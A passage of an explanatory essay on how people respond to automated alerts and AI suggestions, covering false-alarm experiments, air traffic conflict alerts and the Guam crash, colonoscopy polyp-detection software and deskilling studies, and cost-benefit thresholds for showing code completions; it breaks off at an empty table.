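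People can also respond too often to false warnings. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) gave students a detection task that resembled running a production plant, with a warning light that was more informative for some students than for others. The students partly adjusted to how valid their warning was, but those with invalid warnings kept responding to them throughout the experiment. They found the warning especially hard to ignore when it was part of the display they were judging.

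Meyer's results also suggested the distinction between compliance with alerts and reliance on silence. If the two are fully separate, false alarms should reduce only compliance and missed problems should reduce only reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this prediction in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006) and published the experiment as a journal article the following year.

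Thirty-two students did two tasks at once. They had to keep a drifting ball on target with a joystick and press a key whenever a gauge left its safe range. The range changed every 30 seconds, and the gauge was deliberately hard to read, so checking it took some mental arithmetic. Each student completed 80 scored trials, and the gauge left its range in half of them.

A quarter of the students had no help. The rest had an automated aid that spoke aloud when it detected a failure. One version of the aid was always right. The other two were right in 60% of trials, and one made only false alarms while the other made only misses. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

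| Aid | Correct alerts | Correct silences | Tracking error | Average response time to failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 131 | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 98 | 0.42 seconds |
| False alarms | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 | 243 | 1.91 seconds |
| Misses | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 | 182 | 0.88 seconds |

(In the text of the 2006 report, the tracking error is 98 without an aid and 131 with the perfect one. This contradicts its statement that the perfect aid seemed to help, so the table assumes that the two figures changed places.)

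False alarms reduced compliance. Students with the false-alarm aid took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect aid. They still agreed with 93% of true alarms, against 96% in the perfect group, and the delay suggests that they checked the gauge first. Despite apparently checking, they also went along with 35% of the false alarms. Overall, they were slower and less accurate than students with no aid.

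The aid's misses affected students' reliance on it but not their compliance with its alerts. Students whose aid missed failures responded to its alerts as quickly as those with the perfect aid. They also kept looking at the gauge, which let them catch 95% of the failures the aid missed but made their tracking worse.

Surprisingly, false alarms seemed to reduce reliance too. Dixon and colleagues measured students' tracking in the seconds before any failure or alarm. Students with the false-alarm aid could safely have ignored the gauge then, because the aid never missed a failure, yet they tracked much worse than students with the perfect aid. One explanation Dixon and colleagues offer is that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people come to distrust the whole system.

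Another of their explanations is that students looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm. This is quite likely, because the false-alarm aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials. Someone who expects an alarm nine times out of ten has good reason to read the gauge beforehand, even if they fully trust that silence means nothing is wrong. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that false alarms reduce compliance, but weaker evidence that they reduce reliance when alarms are less frequent.

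False alarms do not always hurt the other task. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while watching for conflicts with other aircraft. As the alerts became more prone to false alarms, the pilots complied with them less and their tracking improved. This may be because these pilots dismissed the alerts, while Dixon's students kept checking each one. Dismissing alerts leaves more attention for the other task but makes it easier to miss a real problem.

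### How controllers respond to real alerts

Allendoerfer and colleagues compared 607 conflict alerts and 178 altitude warnings with recordings of what American controllers said on the radio. The alerts came from en-route centers, which handle aircraft between airports, and from terminal facilities, which mostly handle arrivals and departures. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the conflict alerts in en-route centers and 44% in terminal facilities. For altitude warnings, the figures were 91% and 61%.

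These figures resemble the override rates in clinics, and here too the controllers seem to have been right not to respond. The researchers checked a larger sample of 1,573 conflict alerts and 480 altitude warnings, and none of them led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller's failure to keep aircraft separated. About half of the aircraft in en-route conflict alerts were on military, training or other flights with special arrangements. Nearly a third of these alerts lasted 12 seconds or less, too short for any response to have ended them. However, even if one conflict alert in 2,000 led to an error, a sample this size could easily contain none, so the result does not show that controllers would respond to the rare alert that matters most.

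In 67% of the conflicts that controllers responded to, they acted before the alert came on. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were nuisance alerts, which gave the controller no useful information. Adding the alerts that received no response to those that came after the response gives a matching range. A year later, in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), the same researchers put the share of unnecessary conflict alerts much lower, at 62% en route and 44% in terminal facilities. These are the shares of alerts that received no response. The estimates differ because only the earlier one counts a correct alert as unnecessary when the controller is already dealing with the problem.

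Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for a cry-wolf effect, in which false alerts lead controllers to ignore true ones or respond to them more slowly. They examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities and classified 47% of the alerts as false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more true alerts with no response, slower responses to true alerts, or more losses of separation. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the cry-wolf effect appeared to be absent and that controllers often acted before the alert.

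This is reassuring, but a comparison of five facilities is a weak test. Facilities differ in their traffic, staff and airspace, and any of these could hide a moderate effect. The comparison might also show little if controllers everywhere had already learned to discount alerts. The study may not be fully independent of the FAA report, because that report also covered five en-route centers and, according to its acknowledgments, Wickens and Dixon commented on the data analyses.

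Allendoerfer and colleagues took a different view and urged the FAA to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority, partly because the alerts might desensitize controllers. Their study did not test for this, but they had another good reason: each needless alert interrupts a controller, who then has to work out whether it matters. They recommended alerts that become more prominent as a situation becomes more urgent, and a snooze function that lets a suppressed alert return if the situation changes.

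### Why controllers differ from students

Controllers are experts, while Dixon's students had only 20 practice trials, which probably explains some of the difference. But *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that expertise does not protect people from complacency, and the clinicians who dismissed nearly every drug alert were also experts.

A better explanation is that controllers are already watching the aircraft on radar and often see a conflict coming before the software detects it, so the alert is a second opinion. Dixon's students could also see the gauge for themselves, but reading it took effort and pulled their attention away from tracking.

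This explanation also limits what we can learn about compliance from the field study. A controller who ignored alerts but watched the radar well would respond promptly to true conflicts, so the records would look the same as those of a controller who trusted the alerts. The damage from false alarms would appear only when the controller had overlooked a conflict and needed the alert. Allendoerfer and colleagues cite 11 accident investigations between 2002 and 2006 in which controllers did not see or hear an alert, or did not respond to it properly. These cases don't show that false alerts caused the failures, since some of the alerts may just have been hard to notice.

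False conflict alerts also tend to be premature rather than baseless. The two aircraft usually are approaching each other, so the controller can see why the alert came on, but it is false because one of them will turn or level off in time. Allendoerfer and colleagues say that, at best, an alert that comes just after an instruction confirms that the controller did the right thing. By contrast, a false alarm in Dixon's experiment was simply wrong, as is an allergy alert for a drug the patient has taken safely for years.

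If the reason for a false alert matters this much, controllers should respond worse to alerts that have no visible basis. This effect may be present in the upper airspace of West Africa. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) studies a system there that recorded 315 conflict alerts over 11 months, or about one a day. Although that rate is low, the study describes false alerts as a nuisance and a distraction that can add to controllers' workload. It also warns of a cry-wolf effect, particularly where false conflict alerts sound the same as other alarms. Controllers there also used other tools that worked accurately to anticipate conflicts, such as one that checks whether aircraft are keeping to their routes.

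Skilled controllers may make their own alerts less accurate. *Why better operators receive worse warnings* points out that operators change how often dangerous events occur, which changes how likely a warning is to be true. Suppose that 100 conflicts develop in a month, and that the software would detect them all but also gives 50 false alerts. A controller who always waits for the alert gets 150 alerts, of which 67% are true. A controller who resolves 80 of the conflicts early enough to prevent the alert gets 70 alerts from the same software, of which only 29% are true. A low positive predictive value can therefore be a sign of good work, and a manager who compared facilities by their false-alert rates could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

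### The warning at Guam

Organizations can ignore alerts too, by turning them off. On August 6, 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747 from Seoul, flew into high ground about three miles southwest of Guam's airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. In *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), the National Transportation Safety Board attributed the crash mainly to the captain, who did not properly brief and fly the approach, and to the other two crew members, who did not monitor it effectively. It also named as a contributing factor the Federal Aviation Administration's "intentional inhibition" of the Minimum Safe Altitude Warning at Guam, which alerts the controller and is separate from the ground proximity warning in the cockpit.

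NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), an exhibit from the investigation, explains how this happened. The warning had been producing many nuisance alerts. In March 1993, staff prepared new software settings that limited it to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out, which is less than 4% of the area inside the ring's outer edge. The FAA's staff at Guam, its regional office and its technical center reportedly agreed to use the settings until they found a better solution, but nobody documented the agreement. The settings took effect in February 1995.

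A July 1995 inspection report noted that the warning was inhibited. It also mentioned a notice to pilots, but nobody could find one afterward. A new version of the software went into use in April 1996 with the same settings. Flight 801 was inside the inhibited area when it descended toward the hill 16 months later, so the controller received no warning.

The FAA adjusted the warning to reduce excessive alarms and restored it to full operation on August 23, 17 days after the crash. The temporary restriction had been in place since February 1995, two and a half years before the crash. The restored system still gave about 18 nuisance alarms a day. At that rate, the restriction would have spared controllers about 16,000 false alarms before the crash, or about 45 hours of work if each took ten seconds to assess.

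If only one alarm in 16,000 is genuine, almost anyone would doubt an alarm, and a controller might have missed the one for flight 801. But a controller who has heard thousands of false alarms may still check the next one, and switching the system off removes that chance. Anyone who did not know about the restriction also had no reason to take extra care, because a working system is silent too when it detects no danger. The FAA later recertified the warning at all 193 sites that had it, and flight tests at 23 sites found another, previously unknown inhibited area at Florence, South Carolina.

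Allendoerfer and colleagues recount that in the 1990s someone at an FAA facility used a cruder method, muffling the altitude warning's loudspeaker with paper and masking tape.

### When the automation usually works

Silence can also mislead people when a system works most of the time. The best-known experiment appears in a 1993 article by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, an earlier report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), also describes it. Twenty-four adults used a flight simulation with three tasks. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored four meters and corrected malfunctions. When the system missed a malfunction, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice and fix the problem.

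Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For half of the participants, the system's reliability was constant. It caught 14 malfunctions per block for some of them and nine for the others. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels from block to block. Average reliability was 72% in both groups, and only its consistency differed.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but in every later block the people whose automation varied in reliability caught significantly more failures. Their detection rate rose above 80% after the fourth block, while the rate in the constant group remained low. For the last 20 minutes the researchers turned the automation off without telling anyone. The constant group then improved but did not catch up with the other group.

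Parasuraman and colleagues had expected this because of the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that when a device behaves the same way each time, people form a fixed view of it early and then stop questioning it. Surprisingly, participants whose system caught nine of 16 malfunctions did no better than those whose system caught 14. People still failed to watch a system that missed almost half of all malfunctions, even though it didn't deserve much trust. However, each of these subgroups had only six participants, so the study could easily have missed a difference.

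It is also debatable how much of this was complacency. The researchers had told participants to focus on steering and fuel, so some neglect of the meters was reasonable. But they had also told participants that the automation was imperfect and that participants had to catch what it missed, and the varying group did so without steering significantly worse.

Dixon's students caught almost all of their aid's misses, which seems to contradict this experiment. This is probably because their aid missed 32 of 40 failures, so nobody could depend on it. The students also had only one other task, of equal priority. In the flight simulation, people could depend on the automation even though it wasn't reliable enough to be safe, and two manual tasks competed for their attention.

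Adaptive automation, in which software and people take turns at a task, is a more practical way to keep people alert than making a warning system erratic. In another experiment in the same report, 24 young adults alternated between manual and automated control every ten minutes. Automating one task helped them with some of the others, though the benefit shrank with practice, and they did not perform significantly worse when they resumed manual control. The experiment did not test whether periods of manual control make people better at catching automation failures.

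### Advice that is always available

Another approach is to stop giving people a finished answer that they can only accept or reject. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, studied how AI could help pilots divert to another airport after a technical failure, a medical emergency or bad weather. A conventional system recommends airports only once an emergency has begun. The pilots then have to reason backward from the recommendation to decide whether it makes sense, when they are busy and have not been using the system.

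Zhang and colleagues designed an alternative called continuous support. Throughout a normal flight, the system lists the surrounding airports in a table and highlights possible problems, such as a wet runway, in yellow or red, but it makes no recommendations. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that pilots already keep a backup plan in mind while they fly, so the system should help them maintain it. Pilots would then already know their options if an emergency occurred.

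In a study by Zhang and colleagues, 32 professional pilots made diversion decisions with AI recommendations, continuous AI support, both, or neither. The researchers expected continuous support to reduce over-trust but slow pilots down, and hoped that adding recommendations would avoid both problems. They report that pilots decided faster when they had both continuous support and recommendations. They also found that continuous support helped pilots think beyond the limits of the system and that pilots accepted it better than recommendations alone, but that events could disrupt this way of reasoning.

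With continuous support, hints stay on the screen without interrupting anyone, so showing more of them adds less annoyance than sounding more alarms. But pilots can still take the absence of yellow or red cells to mean that an airport is safe, even if its real problem is something the system does not check. It is encouraging that pilots in the study considered factors beyond the system's limits, but a few decisions cannot show whether they would still do so after a year of seeing correct highlights every day.

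AI advisories for controllers involve the same choice. A conflict alert only identifies a problem, while an advisory would also recommend a turn or a change of altitude. In an emergency, the collision avoidance system in the cockpit already tells pilots to climb or descend, and strict procedures set out when they must obey. In 2007, according to Allendoerfer and colleagues, no FAA system explicitly told controllers what to do, although one tool let them compare several solutions. Their reason for caution, that the system usually has less information than the controller about the overall situation, also applies to newer software. For example, a controller who has agreed with a pilot to use visual separation may have recorded this only on a strip of paper, so an advisory to turn the aircraft would be another false alarm.

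## Polyp detection during colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera to the far end of the large bowel and then slowly withdraws it, searching the bowel wall for polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and the doctor can remove them during the procedure. Doctors miss roughly a quarter of adenomas. Computer-aided detection software analyzes the live video and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. *Trial protocol for COLO‐DETECT* describes one such system, Medtronic's GI Genius, which displays a green box on the monitor and plays a sound whose volume staff can adjust. The doctor then decides whether to ignore the marked area, take a sample or remove it.

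The software makes suggestions often because it checks every frame. *Frame-by-Frame Analysis of a Commercially Available Artificial Intelligence Polyp Detection System* (Brand and colleagues, 2022) covered 111 recordings, which averaged about 16,000 frames each. A system that showed a false box in only 1% of frames would do so in about 160 frames per recording, though one box often lasts several frames.

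### False boxes and the time they take

Hassan, Badalamenti and colleagues (2020), in *Computer-aided detection-assisted colonoscopy*, examined every false box in 40 recordings from a randomized trial. They found an average of 27.3 per examination, or 2.4 a minute while the doctor was withdrawing the camera. The bowel wall caused 88% of them, and material inside the bowel caused the rest. Doctors took a closer look at only 1.6 false boxes per examination, for an average of 4.8 seconds each, or about eight seconds in total (1% of the withdrawal time). *Comparing the number and relevance of false activations* (2022) found similar results with a second system, where 1.8 false boxes per examination needed a closer look.

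These systems score very poorly on positive predictive value. In Brand's recordings, GI Genius detected all 118 polyps but produced 101 false boxes per examination, about 95 for every polyp. (The ratio of false boxes to correct ones is lower, because one polyp can set off several boxes.) By comparison, the hourly sepsis alerts in Massachusetts had 24 false alerts for each true one.

Brand's count is probably so much higher than Hassan's because it includes boxes that barely appear. Most of the boxes Brand counted lasted 66 milliseconds or less. In *Benchmarking definitions of false-positive alerts during computer-aided polyp detection in colonoscopy*, Holzwanger, Glissen Brown and colleagues (2021) showed that a system's measured specificity depends on how long a false box must last to be counted. One system had a specificity of 93.2% when the minimum was half a second and 99.8% when it was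 two seconds.

Doctors can tolerate so many false boxes because each takes little effort to dismiss. The doctor is already watching the screen, the box surrounds the tissue in question, and a wrong box disappears without a click. A drug alert, by contrast, covers other work and may require the doctor to look up the patient's history. If each of Hassan's 27 false boxes took seven seconds, like the antibiotic alerts described earlier, they would add more than three minutes to a withdrawal of about 11 minutes, and few doctors would leave the system on.

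### When a glance costs more than time

Recordings show how long a doctor spends on a false box, but not whether it broke the doctor's concentration. Chung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems*, tested whether false boxes affect how many adenomas doctors find. Eight experienced doctors in Seoul examined 3,047 people, either without software or with one of two systems. Both systems found every polyp in a set of test videos, but System A produced many more false boxes. The usual measure of success is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

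| | No software | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False boxes per minute (test videos) | – | 3.28 | 1.24 |
| False boxes over 0.1 seconds (50 minutes of test video) | – | 142 | 21 |
| Time to detect a polyp (test videos) | – | 0.5 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| Adenoma detection rate | 44.3% | 43.4% | 50.4% |
| Patients whose removed tissue was all of no clinical importance, among those with any removed | 23.8% | 29.2% | 21.3% |

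Only System B, which showed fewer false boxes, helped, even though it was slower. If false boxes did nothing but take up time, System A should have helped too. Chung and colleagues suspect a cry-wolf effect, and suggest that fewer than ten false boxes per examination might make doctors more willing to use such systems. But they did not assign patients at random. The developers had also trained the two systems on different sets of images, so System B may have been better in ways that the test videos did not show. The hospital helped to develop both systems, and System A was a prototype of the product that became System B.

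The last row of the table shows another drawback of false boxes. Doctors do not dismiss all of them, and with System A they more often removed tissue that they could have left alone. *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* (Troya, Fitting and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect in an eye-tracking experiment, in which 21 doctors and nurses watched 29 short clips, once with boxes and once without. The typical participant mistook normal tissue for a polyp in six clips with boxes and four without, a small example of automation bias.

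The boxes did not help participants find more polyps or find them faster. The software needed a median of 1.2 seconds to detect a polyp, but participants needed 2.9 seconds with its help and 3.0 without. They may have used the time gained to check whether each box was right. Their eyes also traveled about 7% less when the boxes were on, and 11% less in clips without polyps. Troya and colleagues suggest that participants were waiting for a box to appear instead of searching. That would mean relying on the absence of a box as a sign that there was no polyp, though waiting could also be an efficient way to watch a short clip.

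Doctors can react to false boxes in opposite ways. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian doctors who had used the software. Early-career doctors often responded to every box, including those around tiny polyps that may not have mattered. Mid-career doctors learned to ignore the false boxes after a long adjustment period. Most late-career doctors found the boxes overwhelming and stopped using the system, although several tried it again every few months to see if it had improved. Thirteen interviews are too few to establish a pattern by career stage, but they suggest that no single rate of suggestions would suit every doctor.

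### Evidence that the software helps

In randomized trials, doctors generally find more adenomas with AI detection software. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which the software raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Another meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of the GI Genius Computer-Aided Detection System Versus Standard Colonoscopy* (2025), considers routine use of GI Genius reasonable, but notes that results differed between trials and that doctors often knew whether the software was on.

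Results from everyday practice are less consistent. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* (Maas, Rath and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial in which the detection rate was 38.4% with the software and 37.7% without it. With about 250 patients in each group, the trial was too small to rule out a gain as large as the one in the meta-analysis. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger trial in the US Veterans Health Administration, which randomized whole facilities, 42 to receive GI Genius and 97 to serve as controls. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that the study covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies and that detection rose significantly among doctors of all skill levels.

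Finding more adenomas does not necessarily prevent more cancers. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* (2026) studied about 17,600 procedures, in which doctors found adenomas in 29.5% of examinations with AI and 27.3% without it. The rate for advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, was about the same (5.6% and 5.7%), and most of the extra adenomas were tiny. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (2026) notes that no long-term study has shown whether finding these tiny polyps reduces deaths. It also reports a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps. Removing them may add cost and anxiety without preventing cancer.

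Professional bodies have had to advise doctors while this evidence was still coming in. In 2025 the American Gastroenterological Association issued a "living" guideline on the software, which it revises as evidence arrives, and the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) issued a position statement. Barkun and colleagues cite both on how much results vary outside trials. The ESGE had already warned in 2019 that doctors might lose skill, and it has since published a curriculum on using AI safely. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports that the curriculum also treats doctors' aversion to algorithms as a possible obstacle, and so addresses under-trust as well as over-trust.

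### The Polish study

Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors perform without the software once they are used to it. Four Polish centers introduced it in late 2021 as part of a randomized trial, which switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. They left out each center's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the software. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

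| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterward, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterward, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result. People in the 1993 complacency experiment neglected their meters while the automation was running, but the doctors in Poland seemed to find less even on days when they knew they had no help.

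The bottom row of the table is a reason for doubt. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which the same software raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. If nothing else had changed, detection with the software on should have been about 34%. Instead it was lower than before the software was introduced, although the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps the doctors had become less thorough on all days and the software made up only part of the loss. But a change in the patients or the working conditions would also have lowered detection on days with and without the software.

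Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 after. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, and busier doctors may have spent less time on each. The researchers had no data on withdrawal time and did not know why doctors had referred 37% of the patients. They list the suspension among the study's limitations. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) adds seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

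The decline was largest at the two centers that had started with the highest rates, as would be expected if those rates had been high partly by chance. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors, though the men's drop could easily be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

Even if AI did cause the decline, a loss of effort or attention is a more plausible explanation than "deskilling". Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much in a few months for unrelated reasons, but their experience also makes it unlikely that they forgot how to recognize a polyp. The researchers also suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it.

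In a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors had reallocated their skill. When software reliably points out polyps, doctors may spend less effort on scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or judging what they find. This would be harmless as long as hospitals ensure that doctors can still manage without the software. However, the proposal does not explain why doctors would keep working this way on days when the software was off.

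In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov were more worried about polyps that the software detects poorly, such as flat serrated lesions, because doctors who wait for a box could miss them. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that this could make the loss worse, and said their study offered hypotheses rather than definitive conclusions.

They also repeated the criticism that if using AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, randomized trials in which the same doctors work both ways will exaggerate the benefit, because the doctors' unaided performance will have declined. The Veterans Health Administration study largely avoids this problem because its control group consisted of different doctors at facilities that had not received the devices through the study. Detection still rose where the software was available.

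### Later studies of unaided detection

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. They measured the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. Among the seven less experienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% after its removal. Among the six experienced doctors, it changed little, from 28.3% to 26.7% and then 27.2%. After adjustment, neither group's rate changed significantly between the first period and the last.

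This result is reassuring, but it does not rule out a loss somewhat smaller than the one reported in Poland. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of up to about five percentage points. The measure also excludes polyps under 5 millimeters, where a small lapse in attention might matter most.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest a possible explanation for the difference between the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect may fade once the software is gone. If so, doctors who alternate between working with and without AI should show a decline. But in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) found no decline in unaided detection over three years at a Japanese center that had installed the software in half of its rooms. Doctors who had started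 with high detection rates maintained them, and the others showed no significant change. Pedersen and colleagues point out that ordinary learning over the three years could have hidden a loss. The study is still evidence against a large effect.

There is little evidence on trainees. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, studied only six doctors and found that those who had trained with the software later performed better than those who had trained conventionally. The Polish result is a warning, but later studies have not confirmed it, and the two that tested it most directly found no loss.

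### Showing fewer boxes

The simplest way to reduce false boxes is to show a box only after a detection has lasted a minimum time. Brand and colleagues calculated that suppressing detections of up to six frames, about a fifth of a second, would remove 88% of the false boxes, leaving about 12 per examination. They reported no significant loss of performance. However, a later review, *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* (2026), notes that in the same study, cutoffs above three frames began to miss some polyps, especially flat ones. This makes sense because GI Genius detected flat polyps in only 38% of the frames in which they appeared, and a filter based on duration can remove such intermittent detections along with the false ones.

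The filter would also reduce annoyance by much less than 88%, since doctors barely notice most of the boxes it removes. Participants in Troya's experiment looked at false boxes that lasted under a second for only a quarter of their time on screen, compared with about half for longer ones. Chung and colleagues think that boxes lasting less than a tenth of a second attract little attention and those lasting between a tenth of a second and a second do more harm. In that range, System A produced 117 false boxes in the test videos and System B produced 11.

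Developers can also raise the display threshold. *Direct comparison of multiple computer-aided polyp detection systems* (2024) tested two modes of the Olympus system Endo-AID. The quieter mode cut the share of frames with a false box from 2.5% to 0.6%. It still detected 98.9% of polyps, compared with 100% in the other mode, but it drew a box in 53% of the frames that showed a polyp, down from 66%. Doctors would therefore have less time to notice a box before the camera moved on. *A comparative study benchmarking colon polyp with computer‐aided detection (CADe) software* (2025) compared six settings of three systems and found that the most sensitive settings also gave the most false alarms.

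Better software can improve this trade-off. System B's developers trained it on only sharp images, from almost three times as many polyps as were used for System A, and added a filter that smooths detections across frames. It had fewer false boxes than System A and about the same sensitivity, but took half a second longer to show a box. Another system, in *Automatic Quality Control System and Adenoma Detection Rates During Routine Colonoscopy* (2025), produced only 1.3 false detections per examination, compared with Hassan's 27.3, although different counting methods may explain part of the difference.

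Hospitals can make each box less annoying without changing how many there are. Some of the Norwegian doctors found the sound especially disturbing but did not object to the box, so turning down the volume might be enough for them. Most of the Norwegian doctors switched the software on only when they began to withdraw the camera, which avoids false boxes on the way in.

None of these changes would stop doctors from relying on the software too much, and a system with few false boxes might even encourage it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the software off and separate audits of performance with and without it. The audits would detect a decline, but practice alone may not prevent one, because the Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they were already working without the software on many days.

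## Code completion: deciding when to show a suggestion

The emergency department described earlier chose its sepsis threshold by the share of cases it wanted to catch. Designers can also weigh how much a suggestion helps the person who receives it against the trouble it causes. Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz argued in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) that software should act unasked only when the expected benefits to the user outweigh the expected drawbacks.

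His example was LookOut, a program that scanned each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Let *p* be that probability, *B* the benefit of opening the calendar for someone who wants it, and *C* the cost of opening it for someone who doesn't. Opening the calendar is worthwhile if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is true whenever *p* is above this threshold:

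Threshold = *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

Suppose the calendar saves ten seconds when the user wants it and wastes five when the user doesn't. The threshold for showing it is 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. If the same user is later concentrating hard on something else and an unwanted calendar wastes 20 seconds, the threshold rises to 67%. The threshold falls when the user is in a hurry and would gain more from the help.

LookOut could also ask before opening the calendar. Asking wastes less time than opening the calendar when the user doesn't want it, but saves less time when they do. If an unwanted question wastes two seconds and a welcome one saves eight, LookOut should do nothing when the probability that the user wants the calendar is below 20%, ask when it is between 20% and 60%, and open the calendar without asking when it is above 60%. Users could set both thresholds.

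### The Office Assistant

Microsoft's Office Assistant is the example most people remember of software that interrupted them too often. It was an animated character, usually a paper clip known as Clippy, that offered tips in Office 97. Computerwoche's *Microsoft turns 35* describes it as "intrusive, intensely annoying and widely reviled". Microsoft turned it off by default in Office XP and used its unpopularity to advertise the new version.

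The Assistant grew out of Horvitz's research. Horvitz's *Lumiere Project* describes prototypes that estimated what help a user needed and whether the user would mind an interruption. Advice appeared in a small window that closed by itself, and a slider marked "bother me less" and "bother me more" let the user adjust the threshold for showing advice. But the Office team used the project's statistical models only for users who asked for help. Unrequested tips came from simpler rules, which the researchers feared would distract people.

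Horvitz had a stake in blaming the simpler rules, and nobody knows whether users would have liked a better-timed Assistant. Still, his rule accounts for one common complaint. According to SIGCIS's *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy*, even new users tired of the Assistant once it had made the same suggestion a few times, and a Microsoft engineer said its design suited first-time use. A tip that helps once has almost no benefit the tenth time, but it takes just as long to dismiss. As the benefit *B* falls toward zero, the threshold rises toward 100%, so a system that followed the rule would have stopped giving the tip.

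### A threshold for code suggestions

Code completion tools make suggestions far more often than the Office Assistant did. When a programmer pauses, a language model predicts the next piece of code and the editor displays it in gray after the cursor. Pressing Tab inserts it, and typing anything else makes it disappear. GitHub Copilot made this kind of completion popular, and the code editor Cursor and JetBrains' tools offer it too.

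An unwanted code suggestion disappears without a click, as a false box does in a colonoscopy, but it takes longer to judge because the programmer has to read code rather than glance at a box. Alakmeh, D'Angelo and Fritz (2026), in *An Eye for AI*, tracked the eyes of 35 professional and student developers as they worked. The developers never looked at about half of the suggestions. They looked at the others for about 0.9 seconds on average and left more than three-quarters of those unused.

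Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, a paper that Horvitz co-wrote, applied his rule to Copilot by measuring everything in time. Without a suggestion, the programmer spends some time writing the code, which we can call *W*. With one, the programmer waits for it to appear (*L*, for latency) and reads it to check whether it is right (*V*, for verification). The programmer then accepts it with probability *p* and spends time *E* editing it, or rejects it and writes the code anyway. The two totals are:

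Time without the suggestion = *W*

Time with the suggestion = *L* + *V* + *p* × *E* + (1 − *p*) × *W*

The suggestion saves time if the second total is smaller. Subtracting *W* from both leaves the condition that *L* + *V* must be less than *p* × (*W* − *E*), so the tool should show a suggestion only if:

*p* > (*V* + *L*) ÷ (*W* − *E*)

This is the same as Horvitz's threshold. A needless suggestion wastes *C* = *V* + *L*, and a useful one saves *B* = (*W* − *E*) − (*V* + *L*), so *B* + *C* = *W* − *E*.

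Suppose a piece of code takes 20 seconds to write, or five seconds to edit if the programmer accepts the suggestion. If reading takes 2.5 seconds and waiting takes half a second, the threshold is 3 ÷ 15, or 20%. A suggestion with a 30% chance of acceptance lowers the expected time to 18.5 seconds, while one with a 10% chance raises it to 21.5. The next table changes one thing at a time, except in the second row, which describes a much smaller suggestion. All the times are invented.

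| Situation | Threshold |
|---|---|
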